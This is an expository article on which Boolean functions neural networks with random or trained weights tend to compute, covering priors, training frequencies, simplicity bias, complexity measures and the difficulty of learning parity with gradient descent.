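# Which Boolean functions gradient descent learns most often, and what flatness has to do with it

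## Boolean functions, networks and the probability of learning a function

A Boolean function is a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every string of n bits. AND, OR and XOR are familiar examples with n = 2. Researchers have recently used Boolean functions to study which functions neural networks tend to learn. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a modern network usually has far more weights than training examples. It can therefore fit those examples with an enormous number of different functions, most of which give useless answers on other inputs. Yet training returns a few functions again and again, and these often do well on new inputs.

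Training may find some functions more often than others because far more settings of the weights compute them, which makes a search that starts from random weights more likely to reach them. Another explanation is that the search procedure, gradient descent, favours certain functions, in particular through a supposed preference for flat solutions, around which small changes to the weights do little harm. To compare the two explanations, researchers need to know how often training finds each function and what share of the weight settings computes it. They can't count this for photographs, but they can for Boolean functions with few inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) compare the role of Boolean functions to that of the Ising model in the physics of magnetism, a system that is simple enough to calculate with but still shows the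 behaviour of interest.

### Truth tables and how many there are

The truth table of a Boolean function of n bits lists the function's output on each of the 2^n possible inputs. If the inputs are in a fixed order, the outputs alone identify the function. For n = 2, with the inputs ordered 00, 01, 10, 11, AND is 0001, OR is 0111 and XOR is 0110. Each output can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits.

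| n | Rows in the truth table | Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 7 | 128 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

The blog post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* illustrates n = 4 with images of two by two black-or-white pixels. There are 16 possible images and 65,536 ways to sort them into two classes, few enough for a computer to go through them all. From n = 5 there are too many functions to go through easily, and the experiments in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) switch to random samples of truth tables. Much of the work on training frequencies uses n = 7, where each truth table is only 128 bits long but there are far too many tables to list.

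### What the training data leave open

Suppose a network is trained on a set S of 64 of the 128 rows of a target function at n = 7. The other 64 rows can be filled in any way, so 2^64 functions fit S, or about 2 × 10^19. On each unseen row, exactly half of them output 1. A learner that chose uniformly at random among them would do no better than chance on the unseen rows, and Mingard and colleagues found this when they ran such a learner. More training rows leave fewer candidates, but the 2^(2^n − m) functions that fit m rows are still evenly split on each row outside S.

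So something other than the data must determine which function is learned, and machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias. No bias is good for every purpose, since by the "no free lunch" theorems all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs, averaged over every possible target. A bias towards certain functions helps only if the targets people care about are of that kind.

### A small network and how it trains

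The perceptron is about the smallest neural network. It multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Most versions also add a constant, called the threshold or bias term, to the sum. Larger networks place one or more hidden layers of units between input and output, and each unit passes a weighted sum through a simple nonlinear function. No perceptron can compute XOR, but Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that one hidden layer of 2^(n−1) units with threshold terms is enough to express all 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs. For n = 7, that is 64 units.

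Training starts from weights drawn at random from an initialization distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero. A loss function scores the network's raw output, the sum before the cut at zero, against the correct label. For an example with label 1 and raw output z, the common cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which shrinks towards zero as z grows. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates those changes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which saves computation and adds some noise.

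In most of the experiments on Boolean functions, a run stops as soon as the network labels every training example correctly (zero training error). The loss is still above zero then, because the error depends only on which side of the decision threshold each output falls.

### The prior: what random weights compute

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. For a perceptron with two inputs and no threshold, one can draw the whole map on paper.

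Suppose the weights w1 and w2 are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric about zero. The network outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so the output is always 0 on 00, and it is 1 on 10 when w1 is positive, on 01 when w2 is positive, and on 11 when w1 + w2 is positive. Each of the four sign patterns has probability 1/4. The network computes OR if both weights are positive and the constant 0 if both are negative. If w1 is positive and w2 is negative, the network computes "first input", which copies the first bit, when w1 has the larger absolute value, and "first and not second", which is 1 only on 10, when w2 does. These two cases are equally likely, so each function has probability 1/8. Reversing the signs gives "second input" and "second and not first", also with probability 1/8 each.

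These six numbers make up the prior of this network. In general, P(f) is the probability that weights from the initialization distribution compute f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the full set of weights, p is the density of the initialization distribution, and M is the parameter-function map. The factor 1[M(θ) = f] is 1 if the weights compute f and 0 otherwise. The integral is therefore the share of weight space where the weights compute f, weighted by p, so P(f) is also the volume of f.

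The other ten functions of two bits have a prior of zero. AND is one of them, because an output of 0 on both 10 and 01 requires that neither weight be positive, and then the sum on 11 cannot be positive either. If the six possible functions are grouped by the number of 1s in their truth tables, each group, from zero 1s to three, has probability 1/4. This is a special case of a theorem that Mingard and colleagues proved for all n.

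The prior depends on the network and its initialization, and small changes to either can shift it a lot. With a threshold term, the two-input perceptron can compute 14 of the 16 functions, all but XOR and its negation. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated the volumes for three functions when the weights and threshold are drawn uniformly from the same interval around zero. The constant 1, which is impossible without a threshold, has 13/48 of the volume. AND has 1/48, and OR has 2/48, down from 1/4 without a threshold.

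For larger networks, researchers estimate P(f) by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears. Mingard (2025) did this in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, with 10^8 draws at n = 4, for a simplified network whose first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1. All but 631 of the 65,536 functions appeared. The missing 631 presumably have priors of about 10^−8 or less, but the sample is too small to show how much less. At n = 7, the same number of draws can produce at most 10^8 of some 10^38 functions, so counting gives usable estimates only for the most probable ones.

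### The posterior: random weights that fit the data

Now let the training set consist of the single example 10→1. Eight of the sixteen functions fit it, but the perceptron without a threshold can compute only three of those: OR, "first input" and "first and not second". Their priors are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1/2. Dividing each by that total gives the Bayesian posterior, 1/2 for OR and 1/4 for each of the others. The general rule is

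P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the sum of the priors of all functions that fit S. The data remove some functions and leave the ratios among the rest as they were. OR was twice as probable as "first input" before the example and is twice as probable after it.

One can also sample from the posterior by drawing weight settings at random until one fits the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) call this procedure Guess and Check in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. The resulting function has exactly the distribution P_B(f|S). The procedure needs 1/P(S) draws on average, which is two in the perceptron example but soon becomes prohibitive as S grows. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that one recent set of Guess and Check experiments used at most 32 training examples.

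Beyond that point researchers need a shortcut. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) used the fact that the raw outputs of a network with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution in the limit of infinitely wide layers. One can condition this distribution on the training data mathematically, without searching for weights that fit. The resulting P_B(f|S) is an estimate for a finite network, which should be good when the layers are wide.

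### The training frequency: where gradient descent ends up

The training frequency P_SGD(f|S) is the share of training runs from random starts that end at f after fitting S. To estimate it, Mingard and colleagues (2020) trained between ten thousand and a million copies of the same network, each from a different random start. They stopped each copy after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, then counted how often each function appeared. They discarded runs that never fitted S. The starting weights from which training ends at f form its basin of attraction, so P_SGD(f|S) measures the size of that basin, while P(f) measures the volume of weights that produce f.

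Under these definitions, P_SGD(f|S) need not equal P_B(f|S). As Mingard explains in the thesis, the training frequencies are an empirical distribution that depends on the random start, the course of training and the stopping rule, and they are not a Bayesian posterior.

The two-input perceptron illustrates the difference, because one can follow gradient descent by hand. In the training example 10→1 the second input bit is 0, so w2 has no effect on the loss and never changes. Half of all starts have a positive w1 and already fit the example. They contribute 1/4 to the probability of OR and 1/8 to that of each of the other two functions. From the remaining starts, gradient descent with very small steps raises w1 until it is barely above zero, then stops. If w2 is positive, the result is OR, which adds another 1/4 to its probability. If w2 is negative, it is almost always larger in magnitude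 than w1, so "first and not second" also gains 1/4.

| Function | Truth table | Prior | Posterior after 10→1 | Training, stopped at zero error | Training, continued without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0000 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0111 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First input | 0011 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| First and not second | 0010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Second input | 0101 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
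| Second and not first | 0100 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent learns OR with exactly its posterior probability. The frequencies of the other two functions differ from their posterior probabilities and depend on when training stops. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training past zero error keeps increasing w1. Eventually w1 outweighs any negative w2, and every run that had learned "first and not second" switches to "first input".

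The mismatches in a perceptron with one training example may not carry over to networks with thousands of weights. For these larger networks, the evidence is mixed on the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. Pakman and colleagues describe two recent tests with opposite outcomes. In one, Guess and Check produced networks that generalized worse than those from SGD. In the other, estimates of the volume mostly supported the hypothesis.

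Flatness matters here because it is closely related to volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) quotes an older definition in which a flat minimum sits in a large region of weights that all give a similarly small error, and random draws of weights will often land in a large region. Does training find each Boolean function as often as the prior and the posterior would suggest, and if so, is flatness the reason?

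## Which Boolean functions random weights produce

With random weights, a two-input perceptron without a threshold produces a function with zero, one, two or three 1s in its truth table, each with probability 1/4. The possible numbers of 1s are equally likely for any number of inputs, which gives some individual functions a far higher prior probability than others.

### The perceptron theorem

Let t be the number of inputs on which a function outputs 1. Mingard and colleagues (2019) proved that for a perceptron with n inputs, random weights and no threshold,

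P(t) = 2^(−n) for t = 0, 1, ..., 2^n − 1.

The value t = 2^n can't occur, because such a perceptron always outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. The weights may follow any distribution that stays the same when any weight's sign is flipped. Bell curves and uniform distributions centred on zero both qualify.

For the proof, we draw the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. Each of the 2^n sign patterns has probability 2^(−n). We hold the sizes fixed and assume that no two sets of them add up to the same total, which is true with probability one. Let A be the set of positions with a positive weight. An input X is also a set of positions, those where the bit is 1. We pair each X with the set U of positions in exactly one of X and A. The perceptron's weighted sum on X equals the total size of the weights in A minus the total size of those in U, so the output on X is 1 exactly when U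 has a smaller total than A.

As X runs through all inputs, U runs through all sets of positions, so t is the number of sets with a smaller total than A. This is A's rank among all 2^n totals, counting from zero. Each sign pattern gives a different A and therefore a different rank. Every t from 0 to 2^n − 1 thus comes from exactly one sign pattern, and each t has probability 2^(−n).

When three weights have sizes 1, 2 and 4, adding subsets of those sizes gives the eight totals 0 to 7, and t is the sum of the positive weights. For example, the weights 1, −2 and 4 give t = 5, and the perceptron outputs 1 on five inputs (100, 001, 101, 011 and 111) and 0 on the other three.

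All values of t are equally likely, but the number of functions that share each value varies enormously. Only one function has no 1s at all. At n = 7, if the weights are independent draws from the same distribution, the functions at the two ends have these priors:

| Number of 1s (t) | Functions the perceptron can compute | Prior of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the constant 0) | 1 | 1/128 |
| 1 | 7 | 1/896 |
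| 2 | 42 | 1/5,376 |
| 125 | 42 | 1/5,376 |
| 126 | 7 | 1/896 |
| 127 (OR of all inputs) | 1 | 1/128 |

Far more functions have t near the middle of its range than near the ends. At n = 5, Mingard and colleagues found 370 functions with t = 16, meaning that they output 1 on half of the inputs. The average prior of these functions is therefore at most 1/11,840, compared with 1/32 for the constant 0.

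Entropy is a common measure of how evenly a truth table is split. It equals −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), where p = t/2^n, and is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. The perceptron is thus biased towards individual functions of low entropy.

Functions with the same t can have different priors. Take the function that copies the last input bit, whose truth table is 0101... and whose entropy is 1. A perceptron computes it when the last weight is positive, all the others are negative, and the last is larger in magnitude than the others combined. For weights drawn uniformly from an interval centred on zero, the probability of this is 2^(−n)/n!, which is 1/8 at n = 2. At n = 5 the probability is about three times the average for functions with t = 16, and with Gaussian weights it is about ten times the average. The shape of the weight distribution therefore affects individual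 priors, though it doesn't affect P(t).

### Thresholds and hidden layers

A very small random threshold changes only the output on the all-zeros input, which becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so half the time t goes up by one. At n = 7, this halves the prior of the constant 0 from 1/128 to 1/256 and makes the constant 1 possible, also with a prior of 1/256. But in simulations at n = 7, Mingard and colleagues found that the prior of the constant 0 rose rapidly as they drew thresholds from a wider distribution. Once the threshold outweighs any contribution from the inputs, the perceptron gives the same output for every input, so the prior of each constant approaches 1/2.

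Adding purely linear hidden layers does not change P(t), because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Hidden units commonly use a nonlinear function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For ReLU networks with infinitely wide layers and no thresholds, Mingard and colleagues proved that adding a layer never raises the average entropy of the function, and in general lowers it.

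Adding ReLU layers makes the truth table more lopsided because each layer raises the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs. In a very wide random network, whose raw outputs are jointly Gaussian, two inputs are more likely to get the same label when their outputs are more correlated. One more layer raises a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.61, and the chance that the two inputs get different labels falls from 33% to 29%. In the limit of many layers, all rows of the truth table agree, and only the two constant functions are left. With thresholds, the theorem still holds if their spread is large enough. For small thresholds, Mingard and colleagues could prove it only for networks that are already deep.

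The low-entropy bias disappears for a perceptron without a threshold if its inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The perceptron then gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its truth table consists of 1s. Adding a few ReLU layers or a wide spread of thresholds restores the bias.

Entropy depends only on how many 1s a truth table has, not where they are. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proves a theorem about their positions: in a wide random ReLU network with n-bit inputs, the nearest input with the opposite label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away from any given input. For 1,000-bit inputs, that is nearly five flips. If coin tosses filled in the truth table, some input one flip away would almost certainly have the opposite label. At n = 7, the formula gives only about 0.76,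 and different inputs are always at least one flip apart. The theorem therefore places no restriction on functions that small, and researchers have to rely on counting.

### Ranking the functions at n = 7

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) made the first large count at n = 7 in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They drew random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, 10^7 times from each of several distributions and 10^10 times from one of them. They ranked the resulting functions by how often each appeared. Mingard and colleagues (2019) did the same with 10^8 draws for perceptrons and for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

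In both networks with hidden layers, the probabilities came close to Zipf's law, under which the function at rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. Since the probabilities of all N functions must add up to one, and the sum of 1/r from 1 to N is roughly ln N, the law becomes

P(r) ≈ 1/(r ln N).

For N = 2^128, the factor ln N is about 89. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted no parameters to get this curve, and their choice of weight distribution made little difference. If the law holds for every function, the priors span about 39 orders of magnitude.

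That last step is a long extrapolation. Under the law, only the million or so most probable functions appear more than once in a sample of 10^8 draws. Researchers usually don't plot functions that appear only once, because their true priors may be far below the estimate.

The perceptron with a threshold allows a partial check, because the number of functions it can compute at n = 7 is known, about 8.4 billion. For this perceptron, the probability falls off more slowly, roughly as r^(−0.85). Mingard and colleagues extended the fitted line until the probabilities added up to one, which gave 91% of the true number of functions. At n = 5, where one can find every function, the rarest ones depart from the line.

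In ReLU networks with hidden layers, P(t) is highest at t = 0 and t = 128, so the two constant functions rank first. Functions that are constant except on a few rows come next, on average. A network that can compute every function can produce 128 with a single 1, 8,128 with two and about 2.4 × 10^37 with 64. So even if every t had the same probability, the average function with 64 ones would have a prior of only about 3 × 10^(−40).

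Some functions are conspicuous exceptions to these averages. The perceptron's seven most probable functions with t = 64 each copy one of the seven input bits. They are more probable than any function with t = 47, even though functions with t = 47 have lower entropy. No function with 47 ones has such a regular truth table, so low entropy is only part of what makes a function probable.

### The simplicity-bias bound

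A more general explanation comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a bit string by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A 128-bit truth table such as 0101... has a short program, but most 128-bit strings have none much shorter than the string itself.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, considered any rule that turns inputs into outputs, from the folding of RNA molecules to a model of financial trading. Given the rule, a computer can run through all possible inputs, count how often each output appears, and assign shorter code words to more frequent outputs. A standard coding method gives an output x with probability P(x) a code word of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, which is 11 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The rule and the code word are enough to print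 x, so if the rule has a short description, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) can exceed −log2 P(x) only by a constant. P(x) is therefore at most 2^(−K(x)) times a constant, and a probable output must be simple.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this to the parameter-function map. The inputs are now the weights, and the output is the truth table. The rule is short, because a program only has to put the weights into the network and evaluate it on every row. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, they used an approximation K(f), in this case the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the truth table, based on how well the bit string compresses. The bound then reads

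P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. Dingle and colleagues estimate a as log2 of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest value of K, which usually puts it within a factor of ten of 1. In a sample of 10^8 draws at n = 7, every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound requires.

The coding argument gives only an upper limit on each function's prior probability, so it establishes less than the data show. A simple function may have a tiny prior, and a network that produced all functions equally often would still satisfy the limit. Unlike the perceptron theorem, the argument therefore cannot prove that a network is biased, but it does show that a strong bias must favor simple functions. Dingle and colleagues expect most random inputs to yield outputs fairly close to the limit on a logarithmic scale, but many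 of the possible outputs lie far below it, and they do not know why.

The constants are another gap, because they are guaranteed to become negligible only for very complex outputs, and nobody has shown that 128 bits is enough. Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a compression measure also assumes that the two roughly agree. They don't for strings such as the binary digits of π, which a short program can print but a compressor cannot shorten.

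The rule must also be simple, as Dingle and colleagues showed with a counterexample. They filled a 32 by 32 matrix with random entries of −1 and 1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and thresholded each entry of the result at zero. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the bias was strong, but the frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Writing down the matrix takes about a thousand bits, far more than any 32-bit output, so an output may be short to describe only because the matrix is already known. When they built matrices from a single repeated row, shifted by one place each time, a preference for simple outputs appeared only if that row was simple. The matrix resembles a layer of a neural network, but it is a fixed part of the rule, while in the parameter-function map the weights are the random input.

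### Ordered and chaotic networks

Researchers could do little to test what the bias was useful for in ReLU networks, because they could hardly change it. Without thresholds, multiplying all weights by the same positive number only multiplies the output by a positive number, so its sign, and therefore the function, stays the same.

Mingard and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using networks with tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. When the weights are small, tanh acts almost like a straight line, and the signals from two different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer. This is called the ordered regime. When the weights are large, most units have values close to −1 or 1, and a small difference between two inputs can flip some of them. Each layer then magnifies the difference, so neighbouring rows of the truth table have almost unrelated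 outputs, which is called the chaotic regime.

Their networks had ten layers of 40 units, and they drew 10^8 samples of the weights from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network. As σ_w increased, a function's probability fell less steeply with its complexity. In ReLU networks, the same change in σ_w made almost no difference.

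Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were individually still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Yet most of the functions that these networks produced were complex, and networks trained from such weights did much worse on simple targets.

### Why the number of functions matters

Counting the functions at each level of complexity resolves the apparent contradiction. A simple function may be far more probable than any one complex function, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. P(K), the probability that random weights give some function of complexity K, takes both into account. It is the sum of P(f) over all functions with that complexity.

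The number of bit strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), then

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K).

At a = 1 the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. Even at a = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 would together be 2^16, or about 65,000, times as probable as those of complexity 20. With no bias, they would be 2^80 times as probable, and almost all of the probability would lie near the maximum complexity. This is why truth tables filled in by coin tosses almost never show a pattern.

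In Mingard and colleagues' samples, P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1. At σ_w = 8 it rose steeply with K, because the weaker bias toward simple functions no longer offset the growth in the number of functions with K.

Zipf's law reflects the same balance. If probability falls steadily with complexity, a function of complexity K has a rank r of about 2^K, because about 2^K functions are at least as simple. A probability proportional to 1/r is then proportional to 2^(−K). The agreement is approximate, since Lempel-Ziv complexity is a crude proxy and simple functions can have probabilities well below the upper limit. The coding argument does not require this balance, because it only sets an upper limit on P(f). The samples show that networks come close to that limit.

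Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, report that they could not make the bias toward simple functions significantly stronger, and that too strong a bias could make complex functions hard to find. A flat P(K) leaves functions of every complexity within reach, so the training data can still single out a complex one.

### An exact result for layers of random rules

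For networks with hidden layers, all this evidence for a near-flat distribution comes from samples. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, exactly solved a related model that has no weights. Each layer contains n nodes, and every node applies a randomly chosen Boolean function to all n nodes below it. A single node at the top gives the output. At depth 0 this node reads the input bits directly, so all 2^(2^n) functions are equally likely. Each further layer adds n random functions between the input and the rest of the machine.

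For two inputs, the probabilities change with depth as follows.

| Function | Number of 1s | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each constant | 0 or 4 | 6.3% | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| Each function such as AND or OR | 1 or 3 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Each function such as XOR or "first input" | 2 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

Suppose the upper part of the machine computes a function whose truth table has i ones among its 2^n rows. A new layer of random rules underneath sends each input to a random row of that table, so each row of the new truth table is 1 with probability i/2^n, independently of the other rows. The number of ones drifts at random from layer to layer until it reaches 0 or 2^n. After that, the output stays constant whatever rules are added below.

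Before the constants take over, the drift spreads the remaining probability almost evenly over the possible numbers of 1s. Fink shows that this levelling happens about twice as fast as the loss to the constants. If all 2^n + 1 values of t have nearly the same probability, then a function with t ones has a prior of about

1 / ((2^n + 1) × C(2^n, t)),

where C(2^n, t) is the number of truth tables with t ones. This is the perceptron's even split again, except that every Boolean function is now possible. One can also describe any function by giving t and then its place in the list of functions with t ones. That takes log2(2^n + 1) + log2 C(2^n, t) bits, so the prior is about 2 to the minus the length of this description. The preference for simple functions fades in importance at a depth of around 2^n, or 128 layers for n = 7, beyond which the constants dominate.

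Fink checked the theory by going through every possible machine with two inputs up to depth 4. For three and four inputs he also used samples of two million machines, and the results agreed to within sampling error.

In this model, a function's description length depends only on the number of 1s in its truth table, so XOR is exactly as probable as "first input". At n = 7, a function that copies one bit has the same prior as a patternless table with 64 ones. Random rules treat all rows alike, so the arrangement of the 1s doesn't affect the probability. The perceptron's bias toward copying a bit must therefore come from something this model leaves out.

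Fink conjectures that repeating irreversible local rules generally produces a bias towards simplicity. In *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) found that random machines built from AND and OR gates, or from ReLU units, compute a narrower range of functions as they get deeper. But the range can widen with depth if the machines use majority gates, which output the value that most of their inputs have, or units that output only the sign of their summed inputs. Given suitable starting conditions, the distribution for these machines approaches uniform over all Boolean functions as depth goes to infinity. Majority gates are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone isn't enough to produce the bias. The result for sign units also fits the behaviour of tanh networks, since a tanh unit with very large weights outputs little more than a sign.

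## What makes a Boolean function simple

Networks with random weights are more likely to compute functions whose truth tables are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, or compress well. Entropy measures the first property and Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity the second. Researchers use sensitivity, Fourier degree and the length of a logical formula to measure directly how the output depends on the input bits, which entropy and LZ complexity do not. These five measures can rank the same functions differently, so saying that networks are more likely to compute simple functions is vague unless one specifies the measure.

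### Five measures on four functions

The examples here are four functions of three bits. The constant 0 function outputs 0 for every input, and "first bit" outputs the first bit. Majority is 1 when at least two bits are 1. Parity, which extends XOR to more than two bits, is 1 when the number of 1s is odd.

Entropy is 0 for the constant and 1 for the other three functions, which each have four 1s in eight rows.

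Computing a function's LZ complexity starts with cutting its truth table into words from left to right, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier in the string. Parity's table, 01101001, splits into five words: 0, 1, 10, 100 and a leftover 1. Mingard averages the number of words over forward and backward readings and multiplies it by log2 of the table's length. Parity's table gives five words in both directions and log2 of 8 is 3, so its LZ complexity is 15.

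Sensitivity is the number of input bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. For three-bit majority, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, and two flips do at each of the other six inputs, so the sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5. For three-bit parity, every flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is 3.

If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, every Boolean function equals exactly one weighted sum of products of input bits. "First bit" is x1, parity is x1x2x3, and majority is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2. The Fourier degree is the number of bits in the largest product. Sensitivity is the average number of bits per product, weighted by the squared coefficients, which for majority is again (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

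A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of clauses, each an AND of input bits or their negations. Its length is the total number of bits in its clauses, counting repeats. Three-bit majority is (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3), which has length 6. In the truth table for three-bit parity, no two rows with output 1 differ in just one bit, so no clause can cover two of them. Each of these four rows needs its own clause with all three bits, for a length of 12.

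| Function | Truth table | Entropy | LZ complexity | Sensitivity | Degree | DNF length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 00000000 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 00001111 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 00010111 | 1 | 12 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The last three functions have the same entropy, and majority and parity also have the same degree. Degree is a crude measure because one product with a tiny coefficient is enough to raise it. The AND of seven bits has degree 7, the same as seven-bit parity, but it outputs 1 on only one row and has a sensitivity of just 0.11.

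LZ complexity has a different weakness, since it depends on the order of the rows. The function that copies the second bit has the table 00110011, which splits into four words, as many as majority and one more than "first bit". Renumbering the bits doesn't change the other four measures. Mingard gives a related example. A table that repeats 0100 depends on only two bits, so its DNF length stays at 2 however many input bits there are. A table that repeats 01001 compresses about as well, but its period doesn't line up with the input bits, so its DNF length keeps growing as bits are added.

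The measures differ most for parity on more bits. Parity is fairly regular by LZ complexity. Each extra bit adds only two words to its LZ parsing, which has 13 words at n = 7, while a random table of 128 bits has around twenty. This gap widens quickly with n because the number of words in a random table grows roughly as 2^n/n. But the DNF length of k-bit parity is k × 2^(k−1), or 448 for seven bits, which is the maximum for any function of seven bits.

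### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

A one-line program computes the parity of any number of bits by adding them up and taking the remainder after division by two. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that a small network can also compute the parity of k bits, using a single hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units, because the output depends only on how many of those bits are 1. Identifying the parity of an unknown subset of n bits also takes little data. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from a number of examples proportional to n.

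Gradient descent has trouble learning parities because the gradient is almost the same whichever subset of bits determines the labels. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. With a simple loss such as squared error, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is an average, over inputs, of the label times a quantity computed from the network alone. The squared correlations of that quantity with all 2^n parities add up to a fixed total, so the average parity accounts for only 2^(−n) of that total.

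*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) uses the gradient's variance over a random choice of target function as the standard measure of how much the gradient depends on the target. When this variance is negligible, training goes almost the same way whatever the target is, so the network is unlikely to learn it. At n = 100, a 2^(−n) share corresponds to a typical correlation of about 10^(−15). At n = 7 it is about 0.09, which is small but usable. Takhanov also shows that the limit depends on the input distribution, and that the gradient can become informative when that distribution is far from uniform.

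This argument averages over many parities, so it shows only that some of them must be hard. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) has the same restriction. It proves that no polynomial number of steps is enough for gradient descent to learn every function that ReLU networks of modest width can express, but most of these functions could still be easy. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent, not stochastic gradient descent.

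Shoshani and Shamir proved a stronger result, which holds for each particular parity, including the parity of all the bits. They considered a network with one hidden ReLU layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. Their loss is −1 for a perfect network and 0 for one that always outputs zero. Unless the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large in k, the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−k/18) of zero.

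The proof shows that, for random weights, the inputs that switch a hidden unit on include almost equal numbers of even and odd strings, so their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. The mean squared correlation between the unit's on-off pattern and the parity of k bits is below 6e^(−k/4). A unit with equal weights on all the relevant bits can have a much larger correlation, of about 1/√k. Some weights therefore give useful gradients, but random initial weights are almost never close to them.

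The theorem requires at least 30 input bits, so it does not apply to truth tables with n = 7. The theorem also depends on the network and its starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work in which stochastic gradient descent learns any parity with a contrived network that in effect carries out Gaussian elimination.

Networks meet the same obstacle when they learn to generate bit strings instead of labelling them. If a data set contains only n-bit strings with an even number of 1s, any n − 1 of the bits look random, and the rule is detectable only from all n together. In *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026), Kumar, Zou and colleagues analyse a toy model whose only adjustable parameter is the rate r at which noise flips each bit. The gradient shrinks as (1 − 2r)^n, so at r = 1/4 it halves with every added bit. They also trained a convolutional network on 7 by 7 grids of check bits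 from a quantum error-correcting code. At error rates above about 0.109, the network failed to learn that the whole grid has even parity.

### Networks that are logical formulas

At n = 7, vanishing gradients are a minor problem, and we can study more directly which formulas a network learns. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, built a two-layer network whose weights can be read as a DNF formula. Its first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1, and it is the same simplified network that produced all but 631 of the four-bit functions in 10^8 random draws.

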